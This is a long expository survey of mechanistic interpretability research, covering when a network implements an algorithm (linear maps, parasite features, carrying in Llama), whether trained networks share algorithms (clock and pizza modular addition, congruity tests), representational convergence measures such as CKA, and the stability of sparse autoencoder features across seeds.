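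Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network contains a single correct explanation of its own behavior, and that an account of the network is faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. This excludes accounts that merely predict the right outputs. However, a step such as "$B_1$ is false" is not a list of activations, so someone must still choose a map between steps and activations before comparing them, which raises the same difficulty again. Williams and colleagues deny that there is a single correct way to divide up a network, and would judge each way by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The contrived maps do well on intervention but poorly on the other two.

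### Would linear maps be safe?

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. A decent reason for this is that each layer begins with weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information that is encoded linearly. In the experiments with Pythia, linear maps scored well only once the model had nearly learned the task, as we would want from a test. Sutter and colleagues found this result intuitively appealing but said they could not turn the intuition into an argument.

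*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, for some common types of network, minimal networks that solve the same hard tasks are related by linear maps. If hard tasks leave so little freedom in how networks solve them, linear maps might be the natural way to compare solutions. But the theorem doesn't relate networks to algorithms, and it covers only minimal networks, while most real networks have far more neurons than they need.

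Allowing only linear maps also risks missing representations that exist. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can learn to store the sequence in a form that no linear map can separate. In this form, a direction encodes an item's identity and a magnitude encodes its position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no study showing that a non-linear representation of this sort plays a causal role in a pretrained large language model, though some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

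Nor is a linear map always honest. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a rule that no competent speaker of English follows: after "the man next to the counter", say "is", and after "the woman next to the counter", say "are". Suppose that one number in a network, $u$, records gender as −1 for a man and +1 for a woman but has no effect on anything. Another number, $v$, controls the verb, which is singular if $v$ is negative and plural if it is positive. Both sentences start with $v = -1$. Now describe the two numbers with new coordinates:

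$$p = u, \qquad q = v - u .$$

For the man, $p$ is −1 and $q$ is 0. If we copy $p = 1$ from the sentence about the woman and translate back, $u$ becomes 1 and $v$, which equals $q + p$, also becomes 1. The network now outputs "are". By the usual standard, gender controls the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb and only the choice of coordinates connects them. The numbers are invented, but *Parasite Features* reports that a trained map did the same with a real Pythia model. The paper also proves that a rotation, which has less freedom, can join unrelated directions under stricter conditions.

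Unlike that rule about verbs, carrying in addition is an algorithm someone might seriously propose. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right, but researchers could not find a variable for the carry in it using rotations alone. They could find one when they followed the rotation with a linear adjustment of two coordinates. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and with the adjustment, swaps like this mostly worked.

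Three further findings suggest that the model doesn't use what the researchers found. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. The same technique could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would require. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of directions. This last result isn't decisive, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss.

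In genuine subject-verb agreement, even before any swap, the activations for sentences with singular subjects lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and those for sentences with plural subjects lay in the plural region. In the parasitic cases, the swap had to push the activation into a region where neither original sentence's activation had been.

Chalmers objected that Putnam had considered only what the rock actually did and ignored what it would have done under other conditions. A parasite feature has the opposite defect, because it does what the algorithm requires when someone intervenes but plays no part in the network's ordinary operation.

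## Whether two trained networks run the same algorithm

To check whether a network implements an algorithm, someone first has to propose the algorithm. This makes it hard to compare two trained networks, because nobody designed the algorithms they learned, and they may compute the same answers in different ways. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in modular addition, or addition that wraps around. For example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The networks usually learn a larger modulus, such as 59.

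### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two procedures that networks seemed to have learned. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12, each number is 30° past the one before, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

The clock procedure adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. The pizza procedure instead takes the midpoint of 10 and 3, which is inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the center. For example, the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the opposite side, at 195°. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

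This fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

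The two procedures also give different scores to a possible answer $c$. If $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores from one circle are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \bigl|\cos\bigl(w(a-b)/2\bigr)\bigr|\,\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr) .$$

The clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 for any inputs. The pizza score also depends on how far apart the inputs are, so the right answer scores 0.71 for 5 + 8, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7. Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in one network and found that the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. That network had fixed attention, so it could not easily multiply its inputs together, which the clock procedure requires. A similar network with ordinary attention looked more like a clock. The researchers concluded that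 small design changes can lead networks to "qualitatively different algorithms" for the same task.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza methods are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets us break a sum into easier ones. Since 12 is 3 × 4, we can find 10 + 3 modulo 12 from its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 1, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 1. We can also represent these remainders by placing numbers around a circle. If consecutive numbers are 120° apart, then 0, 3, 6 and 9 land on the same spot, so a number's position gives its remainder on division by 3. If they are 90° apart, its position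 gives the remainder on division by 4.

A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but a circle can still narrow down the answer. McCracken and colleagues found that a typical neuron responds to numbers that are close together on one particular circle. With a modulus of 67, for instance, these might be 45, 56, 0, 11 and 22, which are neighbors if we go round in steps of 11. Many wrong answers are close to the right one on some circle, but few are close to it on all of them. If a network with modulus $n$ uses $m$ circles with frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_m$, we can model its score for $c$ as

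$$h(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f_i\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right) .$$

Every term is 1 for the right answer, so the total is $m$, while the terms for a wrong answer partly cancel. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen circles needed to give the right answer a clearly higher total, with a given probability, grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The number of circles they found in trained networks grew in about the same way.

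They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a graph by visiting all the neighbors of a point before going further out. One programmer might write it with a linked list and another with a queue, but both programs carry out the same search. They acknowledge gaps in the account. Some networks with a single hidden layer use almost every possible circle, and nobody knows why adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the inputs, reduces the number to a handful.

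Whether a clock network and a pizza network run the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is, much as "carrying" covers more machines than "carrying a ten". Neither level of description can replace the other, because the coarse one explains why networks of both types need so few circles, while the fine one predicts which sums a pizza network will answer with the least confidence.

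But the fine description may have been wrong about the clocks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, went back to the original trained models and also trained hundreds of new ones. A clock should place each pair of inputs on the rim of a circle, according to its sum. In the first layer after attention, the supposed clock had instead spread the pairs over a disc, just as the pizza had. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. (The two original networks did differ in how strongly their scores depended on the distance between the inputs, so they aren't alike in every respect.)

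Another design, which keeps the two inputs separate at first, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still put it in the same family, because a linear projection turns the doughnut into the disc. That is a reasonable choice about how finely to classify networks, but someone interested in how much information the layer keeps about each input would have reason to separate the two designs.

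Networks of identical design can also differ. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three networks on addition modulo 53 with different seeds. All three learned to add by rotation, but they used different sets of circles. When training continued with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the networks used more and more circles until they approached the maximum of 26, although one is enough in principle. If the choice of circles is part of the algorithm, these networks kept changing their algorithm long after they had learned to add.

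### Thousands of explanations for one network

The disagreement over clocks raises the question of whether the usual tests would pick out a single explanation even for one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first".

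They searched in both directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average.

They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match had to score perfectly when they swapped activations between inputs, which is the test researchers use for causal abstraction. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, more than 45,000 explanations of this tiny network passed one test or the other.

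As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search that began with algorithms, and none had exactly one interpretation in the search that began with circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction leveled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

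These totals somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both could be true, since a network with redundant parts could easily contain several circuits that can each perform the task. The two *different* algorithms that both got perfect scores in the same network are harder to reconcile.

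Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation need not be unique. If we only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions. If we want a single explanation, the current criteria are too weak. Preferring the smallest circuit did not solve the problem in their experiments, and it would be odd to reject an explanation because it involves one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or combining several kinds of test.

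If each network fits thousands of descriptions, a researcher comparing two networks can probably find a description they share if she wants them to match, or choose a different description for each if she wants them to differ.

### Comparing whole sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing a single description. They call an algorithmic account of a network an interpretation, and any network that fits the account an implementation of it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if both have the same implementations.

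Nobody can list every implementation, so their test works with samples. To compare networks A and B:

1. Find the parts of each network that make no difference to the task.
2. Alter those parts to produce variants. Since the parts that matter are unchanged, every variant of A should have the same interpretation as A, and likewise for B.
3. Draw two variants of A and one of B. Check whether the first variant of A is at least as similar to the other variant of A as it is to the variant of B. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's.
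4. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and repeat the whole procedure $n$ times.

If $s$ is the number of times, out of $2n$ comparisons, that a variant is closer to its own sibling, then

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right| .$$

If A and B have the same set of implementations, a sibling should be closer about half the time. In 100 rounds that gives $s = 100$ and a congruity of 1. If siblings are always closer, $s$ is 200 and the congruity is 0. The test doesn't require specifying the interpretation.

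Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a task where they knew the answer. The network is given ten numbers and must determine whether they are the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates. With three numbers instead of ten, one of the sorting algorithms puts 3, 1, 2 into descending order, adds 0, 1 and 2 to the successive numbers, and gets 3, 3, 3. Since these are all equal, the answer is yes. One of the others replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list. For 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0, 1, but for 1, 2, 2 they are 0, 1, 1, and the repeated 1 reveals the duplicate.

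They compiled each algorithm into a network, then trained 100 variants of that network to respond to interventions as the original did. The variants had between two and six layers and widely varying widths. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hardly possible to tell them apart by their answers. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. The intermediate figure is encouraging because the sorting algorithms share their main step and differ in how they check the result.

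### Naming the recipient

The second test used real language models on indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something, such as Juana when Kristi gives her the mango. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task. Pythia models of various sizes also share a circuit, but it differs from GPT-2's.

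For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads give when the two names are swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Pythia-2.8B matched Pythia-160M, so someone studying how the larger model does this task could start with one about seventeen times smaller. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

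This result agrees well with the earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence than the first test. Models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations alike whether or not they use the same algorithm. A better test would include two models from one family that use different circuits, or models from different families that use the same circuit. The first test comes closer to this, because the variants of each algorithm differed greatly in size.

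Schiffman studied the same task in six models (three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5) and found much more in common. In all six, the computation passes through a small set of directions at each of two places, and a linear map connects the two. The map also transfers from one family to another. The findings are compatible, since Schiffman did not test Pythia. They also describe the models at different levels of detail, and two models could pass information between the same two places while using different attention heads to do it.

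### What the principle leaves open

Sun and Toneva prove that their principle becomes useless without a fixed level of abstraction. If two networks always give the same outputs, we can describe each as a single step from input to output, and at that level they have exactly the same interpretation. So if any level is allowed, any two networks with the same behavior are equivalent, including a network that sorts and one that looks for duplicates.

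In practice, the level depends on which alterations a researcher allows when making variants. Altering only a few minor parts produces nearly identical variants, so siblings will almost always be closer than another network, and the congruity will be near 0 even if that network runs the same algorithm. Larger alterations spread the variants out and make other networks look relatively close. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the alterations determine what the test compares, and note that there has been little research on how to choose them.

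One of their theorems shows why the spread matters. Leaving out some details, it is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_A + \kappa_B + d_{\text{repr}} + e .$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ measures how different the two sets of implementations are, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ measures how different the two networks' activations are. Each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and $e$ collects various errors. If both $\kappa$s are small, similar activations guarantee similar interpretations. If an interpretation is so abstract that its implementations have little in common, $\kappa$ is large and similar activations guarantee almost nothing. The most abstract algorithms are also the most likely to have varied implementations, so the guarantee is weakest for the cases that interest philosophers most.

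Because the test uses linear maps, it might also count two networks as different when they store the same intermediate result in forms that no linear map can convert into each other. Sun and Toneva say that their framework allows other measures of similarity. But more flexible maps would also make it easier for unrelated networks to match, just as they make it easier to match an algorithm to a single network.

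Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it labels parts of speech, and got a congruity of 0.48. That is slightly higher than the score for two sorting algorithms, though the two GPT-2 tasks seem much less alike. They used 0.48 as a baseline and looked for kinds of text that scored higher, such as punctuation at the ends of sentences. Scores from different experiments probably shouldn't be compared on one scale.

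The principle still improves on comparing one favored description of each network. It gives a definite answer to the otherwise vague question of whether two networks run the same algorithm, once someone has specified the task, the permitted alterations and the measure of similarity.

### Five ways to match

Instead of asking for a single verdict, we can ask in what respects two mechanisms match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes of correspondence, which are partly based on how neuroscientists classify cells:

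| Axis | Parts of two networks correspond if they… |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Positional | are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy similar regions or form similar shapes in the space of weights or activations |

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that look mainly at the word or word fragment just before the current one. The networks were Pythia models of four sizes, each trained with nine seeds. In nearly all of them, these heads appeared after about 1,000 steps of training, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the heads developed. Their positions were much less regular. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott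 measured only where the heads look, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study doesn't establish that they have the same function.

Two networks can match in one respect but not in another. Schiffman trained three small networks to predict a sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. In each network, three dimensions out of 64 were enough to do the task, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These three-dimensional spaces were almost perpendicular across networks, so they did not match in configuration. But after a change of coordinates, their contents were almost perfectly correlated and changed from one symbol to the next by nearly the same rules.

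One could object that only function matters, since two parts that do the same job are the same mechanism by definition. Trott agrees that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but thinks the others provide useful evidence. That seems right, though some are better evidence than others. Whether the parts of two circuits interact in the same way bears directly on whether the circuits run the same algorithm, but two circuits may appear at the same time during training only because both networks saw the same text in the same order.

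The axes describe networks as they are or as they developed, but two networks can also differ in how they would respond to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, saved copies of modular addition networks at various points in training, tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, and, 500 steps after the change began, compared each copy with one that had trained normally. The effect was highly repeatable for a given copy. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped to predict it within a single training run, but they did not reliably identify copies from different runs that would respond alike. Using the measurements seemed to improve matching between runs by 16%, but in 30% of control trials, measurements that Truong had partly shuffled between runs did at least as well.

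## Whether the same feature recurs across training runs and models

Sun and Toneva compared how whole networks perform a task. We can also compare individual parts, for example by asking whether a curve detector in one network has a counterpart in others.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality, the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called it deliberately speculative and compared it to Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, one of which (that cells form much as crystals do) turned out to be badly wrong.

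The best example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. The paper reports curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model its team had examined carefully. The weights show how a network builds these neurons from simpler line detectors, and setting the weights by hand produced neurons that behaved much like the originals. But one of the same networks had a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it is hard to say what would count as the same neuron in another network.

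### Comparing whole layers

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a broader claim about whole layers. They claimed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Images and text would be two kinds of shadow, and networks that learned enough from either would form similar representations of the things that cast them. One reason they gave is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so more capable networks have fewer ways to differ.

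They tested this by checking which inputs each network treats as similar. For $n$ inputs, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations in network A are nearest to those for input $i$. The neighbor overlap of networks A and B is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k} .$$

The overlap between two networks is the share of each input's nearest neighbors that they agree on, so agreeing on three out of ten gives an overlap of 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model images from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks also overlapped more with one another.

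Another common score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $A_{ij}$ be the dot product of network A's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average activation, and define $B_{ij}$ in the same way. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}} .$$

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise with a network's size even when the networks have nothing in common. Two layers of random noise with $d$ dimensions each have a CKA of about $d/(n+d)$ on $n$ inputs, so they score about 0.5 when $n$ and $d are both 1,024. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Width affects neighbor overlap much less. The overlap expected by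 chance for $k$ neighbors is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, however wide the layers are.

Gröger and colleagues corrected the score by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, recomputing the score many times, and counting only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

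Two later papers disputed the second half of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that neighbor overlap depends on which inputs are related, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. It therefore compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models shared more of these links even after the correction, but the trend flattened when links also had to be similar in length in both networks to count as shared.

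Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the trees add little to the earlier evidence. They also found that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best score over all layers. For one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They consider it an open question whether networks converge in their overall geometry.

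Shi and colleagues also discuss a finding by Koepke and others that neighbor overlap collapses as the set of inputs grows. An image's ten nearest neighbors among a thousand might all be dogs. Among a million, they might all be spaniels in snow, and two networks can both group dogs together without both grouping spaniels in snow together. The overlap stays roughly stable if $k$, the number of neighbors compared, grows along with the number of inputs. The choice of $k$ therefore determines how fine the comparison is, and convergence in a coarse comparison doesn't imply convergence in a finer one.

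The strongest evidence against reading these scores as a shared picture of reality comes from untrained networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' common design. This doesn't refute Huh and colleagues' claim that similarity grows with ability, but a high score alone is not evidence for that claim.

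Researchers also disagree about what the networks could be converging to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they can't converge to the underlying events, because those events are not themselves a representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that they meant convergence to a model of how probable those events are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a similarly modest reading, but warns that a correlation between activations and a property doesn't show that the activations represent it.

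### From a layer to a feature

If two layers have a CKA of exactly 1, one is a rotation of the other, apart from a constant shift and a change of scale, because rotations leave every dot product unchanged. Every direction in one layer therefore has a counterpart in the other, but we can't tell from the score which directions are features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that measures of alignment usually ignore rotation, shifts and scaling, while methods like the SAE add an assumption that only a few features are active at once. That assumption lets these methods pick out particular directions.

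A score slightly below 1 guarantees even less. Imagine that network A has two independent features, a common one with a variance of 1 and a rare one that is active, with strength 1, on one input in a hundred. The rare feature has a variance of 0.0099. If network B has only the common feature, the CKA between them is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.0099^2}} \approx 0.99995 .$$

The rare feature is missing from B, but this would be very hard to notice from the score. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that stretching all the distances in a layer without changing their order can lower CKA even though every input keeps the same neighbors.

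### Two SAEs on one network

Before researchers can compare individual features, they have to find them, usually with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Paulo and Belrose tested whether two SAEs would find the same features in the same network in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained both SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed.

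An SAE's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched each feature to exactly one in the other SAE, using a standard algorithm that maximized total similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions (what each feature adds to the reconstruction) and once for the encoder directions (what each feature responds to). They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

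Only 42% of the roughly 32,000 features were shared. For a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features look sensible. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of the feature accurately predicted where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, not a list of the features the network uses.

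But the percentages depend heavily on how the SAE is built and trained. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAE more features and rose when they trained it for longer. It was also higher for the older design, which penalizes the total strength of the features, than for the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the older design had reported that more than 90% of features were shared.

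In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on small amounts of data with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already almost as good, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

They also proved that, with enough data, the features will match under certain conditions. Two of these are doubtful in practice. Training must approach the best possible SAE, and there must be only one best SAE, apart from the order of its features. Two runs can differ if training gets stuck before reaching a single best SAE, or if it works perfectly but several SAEs are equally good.

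### Features that come back and features that don't

With only two SAEs, nobody can tell whether a missing feature is rare or just unlucky. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and again varied only the seed. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they counted the number $X_i$ of the other 95 that contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The estimated probability that the feature reappears is

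$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95} .$$

The average was about 0.75, but the features clustered at the two ends. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% reappeared in at most 5% and count as unstable. The other 38% fell in between. (These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the encoder directions no longer have to match.)

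Stable features tended to respond to phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings, while unstable ones more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from written descriptions with 88% accuracy.

The researchers then removed features from the reconstruction and measured the damage. An unstable feature is active on about 0.18% of tokens and a stable one on about 0.44%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Even so, removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's prediction of the next token, while removing the stable ones did much more harm. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a rare feature could have a small average effect and still matter where it is active.

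Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the space of directions they spanned together did. The main directions of that space in one SAE described the unstable features of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose that part of a network's activation lies in a plane. One SAE learns three features, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest directions between the two SAEs are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no features match. But each SAE can describe every point in the plane. For example, the first SAE can reproduce the second's 60° feature at strength 1 by adding its own features at 0° and 120°, each at strength 1.

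Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2 the shared space is much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features fill about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A randomly chosen space of that size would capture about 60% of any direction, so an overlap between two such spaces is less impressive than an overlap between two planes. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that their explanation covers every unstable feature.

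### Removing a feature and its match

All of these studies decide whether two features match by comparing their directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing the features. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch (DINOv2 adds one for the whole image). Li trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and paired every sampled feature with its match in each of the other four, for a total of 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

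For each pair, Li removed the first feature from the layer, let the rest of the network run and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Li then started again from the unedited network, removed the match instead and recorded that change, $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} ,$$

where the sums run over a set of images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first. In the table, a strong match is one whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7.

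| Setting | Strong matches, of 2,560 | Pairs that pass | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6 of DINOv2.

Three controls indicate that the passes are not an artifact of the test. In the first, Li matched features with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In the second, Li paired each feature with another feature's match, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed. In the third, run in two of the settings, Li used SAEs trained on random noise with the same overall statistics as the real activations, and one pair in 5,120 passed.

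Li also made copies of the SAEs in which each feature kept its decoder direction but had another feature's encoder. The directions then matched exactly (a cosine of 1), but none of 640 pairs passed. Removing a feature subtracts its direction multiplied by its strength, so two features can have the same direction and still subtract it from different parts of an image.

We can calculate how much this matters at the layer itself. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the strengths of the two features on each patch, and let $c$ be the cosine between their decoder directions, which have length one. On each patch, the squared difference between what the features contribute is $z^2 + z'^2 - 2c\,zz'$. Adding this up over all patches and dividing by the sum of $z^2$ gives Li's layer error:

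$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho .$$

Here $r$ is the overall size of the match's strengths divided by that of the first feature's. The number $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, so it is 1 if the features are active in the same places and in the same proportions. Suppose the features are equally strong overall ($r = 1$), their directions are almost the same ($c = 0.96$) and their strengths agree fairly well ($\rho = 0.9$). The error is

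$$1 + 1 - 2(0.96)(0.9) = 0.272 ,$$

which is just over the limit of 0.25. If we raise $\rho$ to 0.95, it falls to 0.176 and the pair is well within the limit.

The formula also shows that the usual threshold for a match is lenient. If $c$ is 0.7 and the features are active in exactly the same places, even the best value of $r$ gives an error of $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, about twice the limit. Paulo and Belrose, or Gerasimov and colleagues, can therefore count two features as the same even though removing one changes the layer quite differently from removing the other.

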